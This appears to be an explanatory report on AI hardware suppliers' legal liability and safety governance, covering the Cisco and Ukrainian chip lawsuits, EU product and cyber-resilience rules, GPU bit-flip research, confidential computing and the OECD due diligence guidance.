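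No court has tried the facts of the case. A federal district court dismissed it in 2014, and an appeals court revived most of it in 2023. When judges decide whether to dismiss a case at this stage, they must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. Cisco has long denied the allegations.

According to the plaintiffs, the Chinese authorities wanted a nationwide surveillance system, the Golden Shield, to track Falun Gong members online, but Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it. Cisco's chief executive and other senior staff allegedly met Chinese leaders and supported the system's aims, and Falun Gong members were allegedly called "viruses" in the company's internal files. In 2001 the authorities chose Cisco to submit designs, and later awarded it contracts.

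The plaintiffs, who included victims and relatives of people who had disappeared, said that Cisco engineers in the United States then built software that analysed patterns of online Falun Gong activity, identified individual users and monitored them in real time. Cisco allegedly later added a video system that, combined with face recognition, helped to identify members at protests. The plaintiffs said that officials used the stored information, some of it about their families, to make them renounce their beliefs under torture.

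If this is true, Cisco knew the system's purpose and tailored the system to it, which would probably count as contributing to the harm under the OECD's test. But the plaintiffs also needed a cause of action, which is legal permission to bring a particular kind of claim. They relied on two federal statutes.

The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear claims by foreigners for civil wrongs that violate international law, but it does not list the wrongs. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court said judges could recognise new causes of action under the statute if they were very cautious. The Court has now ruled, six to three, that they can never do so.

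Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, reasoned mainly that such cases inevitably touch on foreign policy and that creating causes of action is a job for Congress. In *Sosa*, the Court had predicted that judges could create a few causes of action without intruding on the other branches, but Barrett concluded that this class of cases "is a null set". Since victims could not sue over the violations themselves, nobody could be liable for aiding those violations. The majority left in place three claims familiar in the eighteenth century, over piracy, offences against ambassadors and violations of safe conduct, but none is likely to help someone harmed by surveillance.

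The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 allows lawsuits, but only against an individual who "subjects" another person to torture. One plaintiff, a US citizen, used it to sue two Cisco executives. The Court held by eight votes to one that the Act does not cover aiding and abetting. Justice Barrett noted that Congress writes such liability into a statute when it wants to impose it, and that "subjects" implies a causal connection between torturer and victim. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Elena Kagan agreed with the result but rejected any general rule that Congress must use the words "aid" and "abet" to create such liability.

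Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the majority had overruled *Sosa* without admitting it. Jackson and Kagan joined her on the Alien Tort Statute. Sotomayor thought that courts should weigh the risk to foreign policy case by case, and that it was small here. Congress and successive administrations had already condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong, the defendant was American, and China had not objected to this suit, though it had objected to an earlier one. The courts were not overrun either, since a study had found that only 300 suits had been filed under the statute as of 2022. She dissented alone on the torture statute, arguing that a company that sets up a torture chamber with all the necessary tools has subjected people to torture.

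The majority's worry about foreign policy is reasonable, because finding Cisco liable would have meant finding that Chinese officials had broken international law. But Sotomayor's approach could have addressed that worry without shutting out every later plaintiff. White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* points out that the Court could have ruled on aiding and abetting alone. The law firm also suggests that settlements, which have cost companies millions of dollars in some of these suits, may shrink.

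The ruling does not clear Cisco, since the Court did not decide whether the company did what the plaintiffs alleged. The Court also did not decide whether such conduct would amount to aiding torture under international law, a point Cisco did not contest at that stage. It did not rule on claims under state law or in other countries' courts, and Congress can still allow such suits.

Since 2016, the Antiterrorism Act has let victims sue those who knowingly and substantially assist certain terrorist attacks. Courts are still refining the standard of proof, according to Skadden's *Litigation Under the Antiterrorism Act* (2026). In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the defendant must have consciously and culpably taken part in the wrong so as to help it succeed. A company that sold ordinary servers to thousands of buyers could probably defend itself on that ground, but one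 that tailored a system to an attacker's needs would have a much weaker defence.

### The Ukrainian suits over chips and antennas

*Cisco* did not affect ordinary negligence claims under state law, and Ukrainian civilians have brought such claims against chip companies. In *Lawsuits*, Curriden (2025) reported for the legal news site The Texas Lawbook that dozens of victims and relatives had filed five suits in a Dallas court. They sued Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD and the distributor Mouser Electronics over several Russian attacks, including one on a large children's hospital. Each suit alleged that the drone wreckage contained parts these companies had designed, made or distributed.

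To prove negligence, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused an injury. The plaintiffs alleged that the companies sold to third parties that they knew, or should have known, were supplying Russia. Government agencies, forensic investigators and journalists had given warnings, but the companies allegedly failed to screen their distributors properly. The plaintiffs also called the chips "dangerous instrumentalities" that nobody should entrust to a known violent actor. Intel replied that it did no business in Russia, had stopped shipments there promptly after the war began, and held its distributors to the same export rules.

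The companies had the suits moved to federal court. Curriden (2026) reports in *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court* that the plaintiffs' lawyers first opposed the move and then changed their minds. One of the lawyers, Mikal Watts, said they had learned that the federal government had told Texas Instruments, Intel and AMD that their practices did not follow export-control law. He declined to describe the evidence.

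Curriden (2026), in *TI, Tech Firms Want Ukrainian Lawsuit Dismissed*, sets out the defences from the court papers. The companies argued that:

- federal export law preempts the claims, meaning that it leaves no room for state law on the subject;
- the plaintiffs had not shown which chips were in the weapons that injured them, or that any breach of export rules had helped Russia to get those chips, some of which it could buy legally before 2022;
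- Texas law does not make a company liable for failing to protect people from other people's crimes;
- the plaintiffs had sued too late.

The plaintiffs answered that the export statutes expressly preserve other legal remedies. They also argued that courts routinely hold defendants liable for foreseeable harm, including companies that fuelled opioid addiction by ignoring warning signs about end users. They blamed the delay on the war and on concealment by the companies they were suing.

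Judge Sidney Fitzwater heard both sides on 19 May 2026. *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits* (Curriden, 2026) reports that Texas Instruments' lawyer, Tom Melsheimer, argued the plaintiffs had to show both that the chips came from these manufacturers and that they reached the missiles through misconduct. When the plaintiffs' lawyer, Robert Julian, said the companies had failed to take ordinary care, the judge asked, "How do we know what ordinary care is?" Julian replied, "Expert testimony and common sense."

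US courts often accept industry practice and published standards as evidence of reasonable care, though not as conclusive proof. A voluntary text such as the OECD's guidance could therefore carry some legal weight if an expert witness relied on it. A supplier's written policy could also be used against it if its staff ignored the policy.

Fitzwater dismissed the case on 1 July 2026. He held that federal law did not preempt the claims, but that the plaintiffs had failed to plead causation (Curriden, 2026, *Judge*). They had to show that the companies' conduct was a substantial factor in their injuries and that the harm would not have happened without it. He did not find that the companies had been careful. His rejection of the preemption defence may matter more than his ruling on causation, because that defence would have defeated every suit of this kind, however strong its facts. Other courts,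 though, need not follow him.

Causation would also be difficult to prove in an AI case. A large cluster has an address, an operator and purchase records, so its chips would be easier to trace than those in a drone, which can come from many makers and pass through unknown intermediaries. But the claimant would have to link the harm to a particular model, the model to the cluster, and the cluster to something the supplier did carelessly. The supplier might also argue that the developer would otherwise have bought a rival's chips and trained the same model. That argument does not excuse a supplier under the OECD's test, but it could defeat a negligence claim.

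Six weeks after the Texas ruling, another group of Ukrainian civilians sued Ubiquiti, a New York company that makes networking equipment. DiCello Levitt's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Russian forces use Ubiquiti's long-range radio antennas to link drone operators with their commanders, and use this network to hunt civilians. One plaintiff's husband died when a drone dropped a bomb through the couple's car windscreen. The plaintiffs' claims include negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it, and aiding and abetting assault under state law.

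The complaint alleges that Ubiquiti had much more knowledge and control than the Texas suits reportedly attribute to their defendants. Ubiquiti allegedly shipped banned equipment directly to its Russian distributors for months after the 2022 invasion, then supplied Russia through Turkey, Czechia and Kazakhstan. Tens of thousands of devices allegedly contacted its servers for software updates, which would have shown Ubiquiti that they were in Russia and occupied Ukraine. The plaintiffs say Ubiquiti could have disabled the devices through an update, and that SpaceX did something similar in February 2026 when it shut off Starlink satellite terminals that Russian forces were fitting to drones.

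These allegations are unproven, and the plaintiffs still have to connect Ubiquiti's antennas to the attacks that injured them. But if a court accepts their reasoning, a supplier whose products send data back to it will find it harder to claim it didn't know how they were used. That could discourage suppliers from collecting such data, although a court might ask why a company had chosen not to know. In Pinsent Masons' *Ukrainians sue US manufacturer over use of tech by Russian drone ‘hunters’*, the lawyer Fiona Cameron sees the suit as part of a trend towards holding manufacturers and others in the supply chain liable for end use. Such suits have had mixed results so far, with plaintiffs losing both *Cisco* and the first round in Texas.

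### Liability for faulty components

The equipment in all these cases apparently did what its makers designed it to do. The law is more settled for equipment that fails. Many US courts follow a rule that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in its 1998 restatement of product liability law. A company that sells a component is liable for harm done by the finished product in either of two situations:

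- the component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm;
- the seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

The Texas Supreme Court applied this approach in *Bostrom Seating v. Crane Carrier* (2004), which concerned a truck seat. Under the rule, makers of sound parts do not have to be experts in every product that might contain them. Building a component to the buyer's specifications does not count as substantial participation, so a vendor could make a custom switch without becoming liable for the customer's whole system. The vendor could be liable if its engineers redesigned a medical model to use less precise arithmetic and the model then missed tumours, because they would have helped to create the defect even though every chip worked.

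The EU's new Product Liability Directive has a similar rule for components. It covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern those already sold by then. Pinsent Masons notes that the new directive expressly includes standalone software. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract.

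Under the directive, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer integrated or connected it, or authorised someone else to do so. The injured person can claim the full amount from either company. If the component's maker is outside the EU, the importer is liable too. A distributor can become liable if it fails to identify its supplier, or a liable company based in the EU, within a month of being asked.

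The component maker is not liable if the defect comes from the finished product's design or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave the component maker. It may also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A component that was sound when sold can still become defective later, for example through a faulty driver update from its maker.

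### One patient, two causes

Suppose an AI system in a hospital recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, a doctor follows the recommendation and the patient is badly injured. The chips may have calculated correctly, but the developer had trained the model on records with misplaced decimal points. Or the model may have been sound, but one chip had a flaw that occasionally made it multiply wrongly without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption.

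If the model was at fault, the chip designer would probably owe the patient nothing under either the US or the EU rule, because its product was not defective and it took no part in designing the system. The patient could sue the developer, whose software is a product under the EU directive. US courts disagree about whether software counts as a product, so a patient in the US might have to prove negligence by the developer or the hospital. The chip designer would be at greater risk if its engineers had helped to adapt the model.

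If the chip was defective, its designer could be liable in both the United States and the EU. In the United States, a manufacturer is generally liable for a manufacturing defect even if it was careful. In the EU, the patient could seek compensation from the developer or the chip company. The chip company could respond that the defect lay in the system's design, because the developer had switched off error checking to gain speed.

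The patient's main difficulty could be proving the claim, because a silent error leaves no message in the logs and the chip may pass its next test. Under the EU directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A supplier that keeps good records of faults, tests and firmware versions has a better chance of rebutting these presumptions.

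The chip's location also matters. A chip inside a scanner is plainly a component, but if the system runs in a rented data centre, the chip company could argue that the developer never integrated the chip into anything and did not know which one it was using. The patient could reply that the developer authorised the connection by choosing the cloud service. The directive's wording allows both arguments, and courts have not yet had a chance to decide between them.

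The directive would allow claims only by people, not companies, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It would exclude property used only for work and data used even partly for work. A cloud operator whose customer loses a month of model training has to rely on its contract with the supplier, which may cap the damages. A dissident whom the police arrest with the help of a working server could not claim against its maker under the directive, because the server was not faulty.

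A claimant might still argue that a working chip is defective because it lacks a safeguard. The Ubiquiti plaintiffs make this argument about antennas that the company allegedly could not, or would not, switch off remotely. In many US states, they would have to show that a safer design was feasible. The argument would be easier to make about AI chips if remote shut-off or location checks became common, or if Congress passed one of the bills that would require chips to verify their location. But a court would have to accept that a product can be defective because it works for the wrong person, which goes well beyond the ordinary idea of a fault.

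## Telling security and privacy controls apart from safety governance

When customers or investors ask a hardware supplier about AI safety, it may answer with security certificates, privacy assessments and test results. Even if these are genuine, they may not show whether anyone at the company would act if a customer used its chips to do serious harm. Security controls protect products, systems and data from unauthorised access, tampering or disruption. Privacy controls limit what an organisation does with information about people. Safety governance deals with harm from AI systems, which can happen without anyone breaking into a computer or misusing personal data.

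### Three questions to ask about any control

Three questions are usually enough to tell what a control is for:

1. Who does it protect?
2. From what failure?
3. Who can decide to stop the activity that is causing the harm?

A typical security control protects the supplier or its customer from an intruder, and the security team can cut off the intruder's access. Safety governance protects people outside the sale from a harmful AI system, and it gives a named person the authority to refuse, delay or end the supply of hardware. Suppliers can easily neglect to assign this authority. A company may publish a policy against harmful uses of its chips, but if nobody has the authority to delay a $500 million order, the policy is unlikely to protect anyone.

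Another way to separate safety from security is by intention. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and AI security as withstanding deliberate attacks on a system. They compare the difference to protecting a message from noise and protecting it from forgers. A checksum, a short number calculated from the message, lets the recipient notice if noise has garbled it. But a forger can alter the message and calculate a new checksum, so guarding against forgers takes a secret key.

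This distinction is useful to engineers because accidents and attacks call for different tools, but it works less well for hardware suppliers. A developer who trains a model to break into power stations intends the harm, so it isn't an accident, but the developer hasn't attacked the chips or the model either. Lin, Sun and Shroff acknowledge that other work, including the *International AI Safety Report*, counts malicious use as a safety problem. That broader meaning suits suppliers better, since people need protection from a blackout whether or not anyone intended it.

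### What the usual evidence covers

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company identifies the risks to its information, chooses controls and keeps checking that they work, and an outside body can certify that it does so. The certificate applies only to a stated scope, which might be the head office's computers and not the products. (ISO/IEC 42001, which has a confusingly similar number, is about managing AI.)

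A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on the controls of a company that provides a service, such as remote maintenance of servers. It always covers security, and the company can choose to add availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. A "type 1" report covers the design of the controls as of one date. For a "type 2" report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over several months. Neither type covers what customers do with the servers.

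With secure boot, a chip checks the digital signature on its firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware, and blocks any version the manufacturer has not approved. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a 2024 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the iPhone as an example and notes that some chip firms already use similar features. The check covers only the firmware, so it does not restrict which models a server's owner can train.

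Vulnerability handling is how a supplier receives reports of flaws, fixes them and tells its customers. Supply-chain security means checking that parts and software are genuine and that nobody has tampered with them on the way to the customer. Checking where finished chips go after the sale is a separate task, often done by different staff, though it is easily confused with supply-chain security.

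In a privacy impact assessment, an organisation works out how a planned use of personal data could harm the people concerned and how to reduce the risk. For high-risk uses, EU data protection law requires an assessment from the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A chipmaker would assess its own support records, for example, and a police force would assess its own face-recognition database. A privacy impact assessment is closer to safety governance than the other usual evidence because it protects people outside the company and can lead managers to cancel a project, although a supplier's assessment covers only its own projects and not its customers'.

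Confidential computing keeps data encrypted or sealed off while a chip processes it, so even the company running the data centre should be unable to read it. This protects customers well but can make safety governance harder.

### A secure cluster with a dangerous model

Suppose a company lawfully buys 50,000 accelerators and runs them in its own data centre. Its auditors find that every login is authorised, every server runs signed firmware, and staff install security updates within days. The training data contains no information about identifiable people. But the company is training a model to find and exploit flaws in the software of hospitals and water utilities, and it plans to publish the weights for anyone to download.

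The cluster passes every security and privacy audit, and every control works as intended. The controls protect the owner from intruders, but the owner is also the one who can decide to stop the training. Good security even helps the project by keeping out rivals and saboteurs who might interrupt it. The audits don't cover the risk to patients whose hospital might lose its computers.

An auditor could fairly say that the job never included judging the model, and the auditor was not wrong to pass the cluster. It would be a mistake, though, for the hardware supplier to present that audit as evidence that its own safety governance was adequate.

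### What the Cyber Resilience Act asks of hardware makers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) turns many good security practices into legal duties. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, which includes servers, switches and many chips. Products developed only for defence or national security are exempt.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report attacks that exploit a vulnerability in their product and severe incidents that affect its security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month of the fuller notification. These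 duties also apply to products already on the market.

Most of the other requirements start on 11 December 2027, and they apply to older products only if someone substantially modifies them. Manufacturers will have to:

- assess the product's cybersecurity risks, and sell it with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities;
- protect it against unauthorised access, and protect the data it handles;
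- check that parts from other companies do not weaken its security;
- keep a list of its software components, fix vulnerabilities without delay, and support it for at least five years, or for its expected life if that is shorter.

A manufacturer that breaks these rules or the reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Switches, and processors with security-related functions, are among the "important" products that can face stricter checks before sale. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of guidance that the Commission adopted in July, a manufacturer must reduce risks to the level the law requires and cannot set that level by its own appetite for risk or the cost of a fix.

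The Act protects some people besides the product's owner. Manufacturers must consider the health and safety of users and limit the damage a product could do to other networks, for example if an attacker used a switch to flood them with traffic. But the Act treats a vulnerability as exploited only if a malicious actor used it without the system owner's permission, and it requires products to protect data and programs from changes that the user has not authorised. The owner of the 50,000 accelerators authorised everything, so a supplier that learned about the hospital-hacking model would have nothing to report under these rules.

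EU law also separates security from other qualities of an AI system. If a high-risk AI system falls under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. The provider still has to show separately that the system is accurate and robust. Orrick reports that the Commission may issue guidance on how the two Acts fit together.

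### Where security also protects the public

Security controls can also contribute to safety. A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and can ban users who keep making them. Someone who steals the model's weights can run it without the bans and may be able to train away the refusals. If the model could help someone build a weapon, a control that prevents the theft protects the public as well as the developer's investment.

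For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would most improve AI security. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing model weights came eighth. Several of the paper's authors work for a company that sells AI security services, but the case for protecting weights doesn't depend on this ranking.

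Resistance to tampering can also support safety. If a data-centre operator relies on activity logs to detect misuse, someone who replaces a server's firmware might be able to switch the logs off. Secure boot makes that harder. CNAS cautions that commercial chips are not usually designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to them. A supplier that advertises tamper resistance should therefore specify what kind of attacker its product is designed to resist.

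Hardware faults can damage a model's output directly. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed that one user of an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU also available in the cloud, could change another user's data in the GPU's memory. They produced eight bit-flips, in which a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse, across four sections of memory, and tried four of them on five image-recognition models. The most damaging single flip cut one model's accuracy from about 80% to 0.02%.

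Those were the worst results from 50 attempts per model, and two of the four flips made almost no difference. Two other Nvidia GPUs, including the A100 data-centre chip, showed no flips. Still, a model that has passed every safety test can become useless if one bit of one weight changes, and its developer may not know why.

The 2025 attack assumed that error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits, was switched off. Nvidia recommended switching it on as the main defence, though this slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10%. But Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation GPUs, compared with 16 in the earlier attack. These included 387 double flips, which this kind of error correction can detect but not repair, and two triple flips, which it can miss. With error correction on, the researchers could still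 cause an A6000 to fail about once an hour on average. They also showed that an ordinary user could take control of the whole system.

The four GPUs use a different type of memory from the chips in the largest training clusters, so the result may not apply to those chips. It still means that a supplier has to revisit its advice. The researchers told Nvidia in April 2026, and Nvidia asked them to wait until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice. A customer who switched on error correction in 2025 and assumed the problem was solved would have needed to see that notice.

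### Functional safety and reliability

A reliable chip keeps running and calculates correctly. Functional safety is the narrower task of preventing injury when electronics malfunction. The car industry's main standard for this is ISO 26262. Under it, engineers list the hazards that a malfunction could cause, such as a car braking for no reason on a motorway. They grade each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could regain control. The strictest grade is ASIL D. A chip for an ASIL D system might do each calculation on two cores and compare the answers, so that the car can slow down safely if they differ.

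Functional safety protects drivers and pedestrians, so on the first of the three questions it looks like safety governance, but it addresses a different kind of failure. Suppose a driving model does not recognise a child in a dragon costume because its training images contained nothing similar. Both cores produce the same wrong answer, and the chip has no fault to detect. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from vehicle functions that have no fault but are not good enough for the situation.

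A supplier may be right to call its car chips "safe" because they meet ISO 26262, but that claim is about malfunctions. It is not evidence of how a model will behave on those chips, let alone of what customers do with the company's data-centre products.

### How confidential computing hides a customer's work

Companies have long encrypted data on disks and networks. But a chip normally has to work on decrypted data, which a dishonest administrator or an intruder might copy from memory. Confidential computing protects data while the chip works on it by using a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware seals off from everything else, including the operator's own software for dividing a server among its tenants.

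The customer first asks the device for an attestation, a cryptographic proof of its identity and of the software it is running. If the proof is satisfactory, the customer releases the key to its data, and the data is decrypted only inside the sealed environment. Nvidia extended this protection to its GPUs with the generation that includes the H100, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). The processor's hardware prevents the GPU from reading the sealed memory directly. Nvidia explains that its driver therefore encrypts the data and passes it through a shared area of memory.

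In *What Is Confidential Computing?*, Nvidia promises that no model provider, infrastructure operator or privileged insider will see the data. But *SoK* (2025), a study of public cloud services that use the technique, found that they fall short of the ideal, partly because customers often still have to trust firmware that the cloud provider supplies and controls.

A hospital that rents GPUs to analyse patients' scans has good reason to want this protection, and so does a developer who fears the theft of its weights. Confidential mode also blocks the *GPUHammer* attack on other users' data, because it reserves each GPU for one customer. But the same protection would hide the training of a model for attacking hospitals. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that cloud providers may need advances in confidential computing before they can monitor the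 content of such workloads. Gekker and colleagues write that companies lack monitoring tools that work within the protected environment, and are unsure how to handle an incident when they cannot look inside.

How much visibility a company loses depends on what it could see before. A cloud operator can still measure how much computing a customer uses, but it can no longer inspect the memory after a credible complaint. A chip designer loses much less because it seldom has access to customers' machines. Even the chip handles only very basic instructions, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out, and it can be hard to tell from them what the program is for.

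The case for withholding confidential computing from customers is therefore weak. Withholding it would expose hospitals' data and make models easier to steal, and the chip designer would learn almost nothing. Suppliers and operators would do better to question high-risk customers before the work begins, since they may be unable to check afterwards. Confidential computing might eventually help with checking too. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes how a customer could use it to prove one fact about its work without revealing the rest.

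### Sorting one supplier's controls

Suppose a server builder sends a large investor a list of twelve controls titled "Our approach to AI safety". The investor asks the three questions about each control.

| Control | Who is protected? | From what failure? | Who can stop what? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The supplier and its partners | Theft or loss of company information | Security chief can cut off access | Security |
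| SOC 2 report on remote maintenance | Customers | Intrusion through the service | Service manager can suspend the service | Security |
| Secure boot | The server's owner | Unapproved firmware | The chip blocks it automatically | Security |
| Vulnerability handling | Customers | Exploitable flaws | Product security team can hold back a release | Security |
| Confidential computing | Customers | An operator or intruder reading data | Customer can withhold its key | Security |
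| Checks on incoming parts | Customers | Counterfeit or altered parts | Purchasing manager can reject a batch | Security |
| Privacy impact assessment of support data | People in the data | Misuse of personal data | Management can cancel the collection | Privacy |
| Deletion of support logs after 30 days | People in the logs | Needless storage of personal data | Deletion is automatic | Privacy |
| Error-correcting memory | Customers and their users | Flipped bits | The GPU stops if it cannot repair an error | Reliability |
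| ISO 26262 process for car computers | Road users | Electronic malfunctions | Chief engineer can hold back a release | Reliability |
| Export screening | The public | Diversion to forbidden buyers | Compliance officer can block an order | Safety governance |
| Published AI principles | People affected by customers' AI | Harmful use | Nobody | Safety governance |

The list contains six security controls, two privacy controls, two reliability controls and two safety governance controls. Some of the labels are debatable. Confidential computing could count as a privacy control when the data is about patients, and error-correcting memory could count as a security control because it is now partly a defence against attackers, but relabelling them would not increase the number of safety governance controls.

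Export screening is a borderline case, because the government decides which buyers to forbid and the supplier mainly obeys. It belongs under safety governance because it protects people outside the sale and lets someone block an order. But it would not stop a lawful buyer such as the owner of the 50,000 accelerators. The AI principles cover harmful use by lawful buyers, but they give nobody the authority to act.

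The supplier has a statement of principles but no working control over sales to lawful buyers. Its staff don't have to ask what an unusually large order is for. A human rights group with evidence of abuse has nobody to send it to, and the supplier has no plan for a customer whose conduct becomes alarming after delivery. The supplier should probably start by giving a senior manager outside the sales department the power to hold an order, because buyers' answers and outside complaints will achieve little if nobody can act on them.

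## Choosing a framework to follow

A hardware supplier that finds gaps like these can turn to the many voluntary frameworks for managing AI risk that governments, standards bodies and industry groups have published. The law firm Ropes & Gray counts about 20 frameworks in the comparison tables of the OECD's AI guidance, though these include binding laws such as the EU's AI Act. Most of the voluntary ones are for companies that build or use AI systems, so a supplier can follow one fully without checking who buys its chips.

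The OECD guidance is the best place to start because it names hardware suppliers and covers what customers do with those suppliers' products. The OECD released it at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 and says that all its member countries, 17 other governments and the EU back it.

### Where hardware suppliers fit in

The OECD sorts companies into three groups by what they do:

- Group 1 supplies the inputs to AI systems. It includes semiconductor manufacturers and distributors, network equipment vendors and other hardware makers, as well as investors, cloud operators and firms that label data.
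- Group 2 designs, develops, deploys or operates AI systems.
- Group 3 uses AI systems in its business, as a bank or a car factory might.

A company can belong to several groups at once. Nvidia is in Group 1 when it sells accelerators, in Group 2 when it releases a model, and in Group 3 if it uses AI to sort job applications. The OECD expects such a company to tailor its due diligence to each activity, so testing its models carefully would not excuse it from taking care over its chip sales.

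The guidance does not cover the hardware's own supply chain, including mining and component manufacturing, which the OECD covers in separate texts. A network switch maker that suspects forced labour at a circuit-board factory will need those texts.

### The six steps at a chip or switch company

The OECD divides due diligence into six steps, which a company repeats and often carries out at the same time.

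Step 1 is to build responsible conduct into policies and management. The board and senior managers take responsibility, and staff whose decisions affect the risk get specific duties. At a chip company, those staff are probably the account managers and the engineers who adapt clusters for customers, more than the people who write the sustainability report. The OECD also suggests setting risk thresholds that trigger deeper checks, giving staff a way to raise concerns, and including the policy in their appraisals. Appraisals matter because a salesperson who earns commission on every deal has little reason to question one. The company should also explain its expectations to distributors and customers.

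In step 2, the company looks for harm that has happened or might happen. The OECD asks suppliers of inputs to first identify which of their business partners develop AI systems and what types they develop. A switch maker with thousands of customers could start with those that buy equipment for back-end networks, since these networks are rarely needed for anything but AI or scientific computing. It would then question the high-risk customers and judge whether it is causing, contributing to or only linked to any harm.

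Few companies can deal with every risk at once, so the OECD asks them to rank risks by likelihood and severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be reversed. Suppose a chip designer learns that shops using its chips in security cameras often mistake customers for thieves, and that a government customer might use a cluster of its chips to find dissidents. The mistakes in shops are much more likely, but they are easier to remedy than the government's use, which could lead to executions. The OECD lets the company decide which risk comes first, but expects it to monitor both, be ready to respond to the one it considers more significant, and be able to defend its choice.

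Step 3 is to stop, prevent or reduce the harm. If the company's own engineers are tuning a system that the police use to track a minority, the company should stop that work. If the company is only linked to the harm, it should use its leverage over the customer and consider ending the relationship as a last resort. If an activity is hard to end quickly, for example because of a long support contract, the OECD suggests a roadmap for ending it and says the company may benefit from explaining the difficulty in public.

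Step 4 is to track whether these measures work, by having the company's staff or outsiders review them periodically and by reassessing business partners. For example, a supplier that flagged 40 orders in a year and approved them all without conditions should ask whether its checks are changing anything.

In step 5, the company publishes its policies, the main risks it has found, how it ranked them and what it did about them. It can hold back commercially sensitive information, but the OECD expects a good-faith effort to communicate.

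In step 6, a company that caused or contributed to a harm should help to remedy it, perhaps with compensation, medical care, an apology or a policy change that prevents a repeat. If the company is only linked to the harm, the OECD expects it to press the customer to provide the remedy.

### Limits of the OECD guidance

The guidance is voluntary, and the OECD warns companies not to treat it as a blueprint for complying with the law. However, each government that adopts the OECD's guidelines for multinationals runs a National Contact Point, which promotes the guidelines and handles complaints about companies. Any person or organisation can complain about a company that is based or operates in the country, even if the alleged harm happened elsewhere. A human rights group could therefore complain to the French contact point about an American switch maker with a French branch, over surveillance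 in a third country. The contact point can arrange mediation and must publish a statement at the end, but it cannot fine the company or order it to pay.

Hardware suppliers also get little advice written specifically for them. The OECD acknowledges that most of its examples are for Group 2. More than 40 of the numbered examples are for Group 2 alone, while only four single out suppliers of inputs, and two of those also apply to companies that use AI. The OECD has separate lists for developers and users on preventing harm that they cause or contribute to, but none for suppliers of inputs. Even the suggestion of a system for flagging high-risk sales appears in a list for Group 2, but hardware suppliers should use it too, because it suits them at least as well.

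It can also be hard to say when a company has failed, because the OECD calls due diligence "a standard of improvement" and does not expect perfection. That is fair to a company that has just started, but it could excuse one that improves very slowly. The OECD does expect companies to set themselves targets and deadlines, so someone judging a supplier can ask for these and compare them with what the supplier has done.

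### Control points

Chipmakers may also face checks by other companies. The OECD advises companies to find out whether the control points in their supply chain carry out due diligence, and its examples of control points are semiconductor manufacturers, foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt for many uses) and very large online platforms. If they do, the OECD says, this gives "some comfort" that somebody has dealt with the risks, without a detailed investigation of every other company in the chain.

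A cloud operator might do this by adding a clause to its next chip contract that requires the chip designer to meet the OECD's expectations. Companies can also share information confidentially or set up an industry-wide scheme. The OECD separately encourages investors in AI to include these risks in their analysis, question companies directly, and, if that fails, file shareholder resolutions or sell their shares.

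Investor pressure can produce results, though perhaps modest ones. The OECD reports that since 2022 a group of investors has approached 44 of the 150 companies in a benchmark of digital firms, concentrating on those with no public AI principles. By 2023, 14 more companies had published principles, bringing the total to 47, though some might have done so anyway. Principles are also among the easiest things for a company to produce, as the server builder's list in the previous section showed.

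Regulation and audits provide less assurance for chips than for online platforms. The OECD lists being subject to regulation and audits, now or soon, as one feature of a control point. Its examples are the EU's AI Act, its due diligence directive and its Digital Services Act, which regulates online services. None of these laws requires an auditor to examine how a chipmaker screens its customers.

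Companies could also end up relying on each other's policies. A cloud operator may be satisfied that its chip designer has a policy on harmful use, and the chip designer that the cloud operator has rules for tenants, without either having looked at the tenant. Customers and investors can reduce this danger by asking about decisions as well as policies. For example, they can ask how many orders the chip designer put on hold last year, who put them on hold and what happened next.

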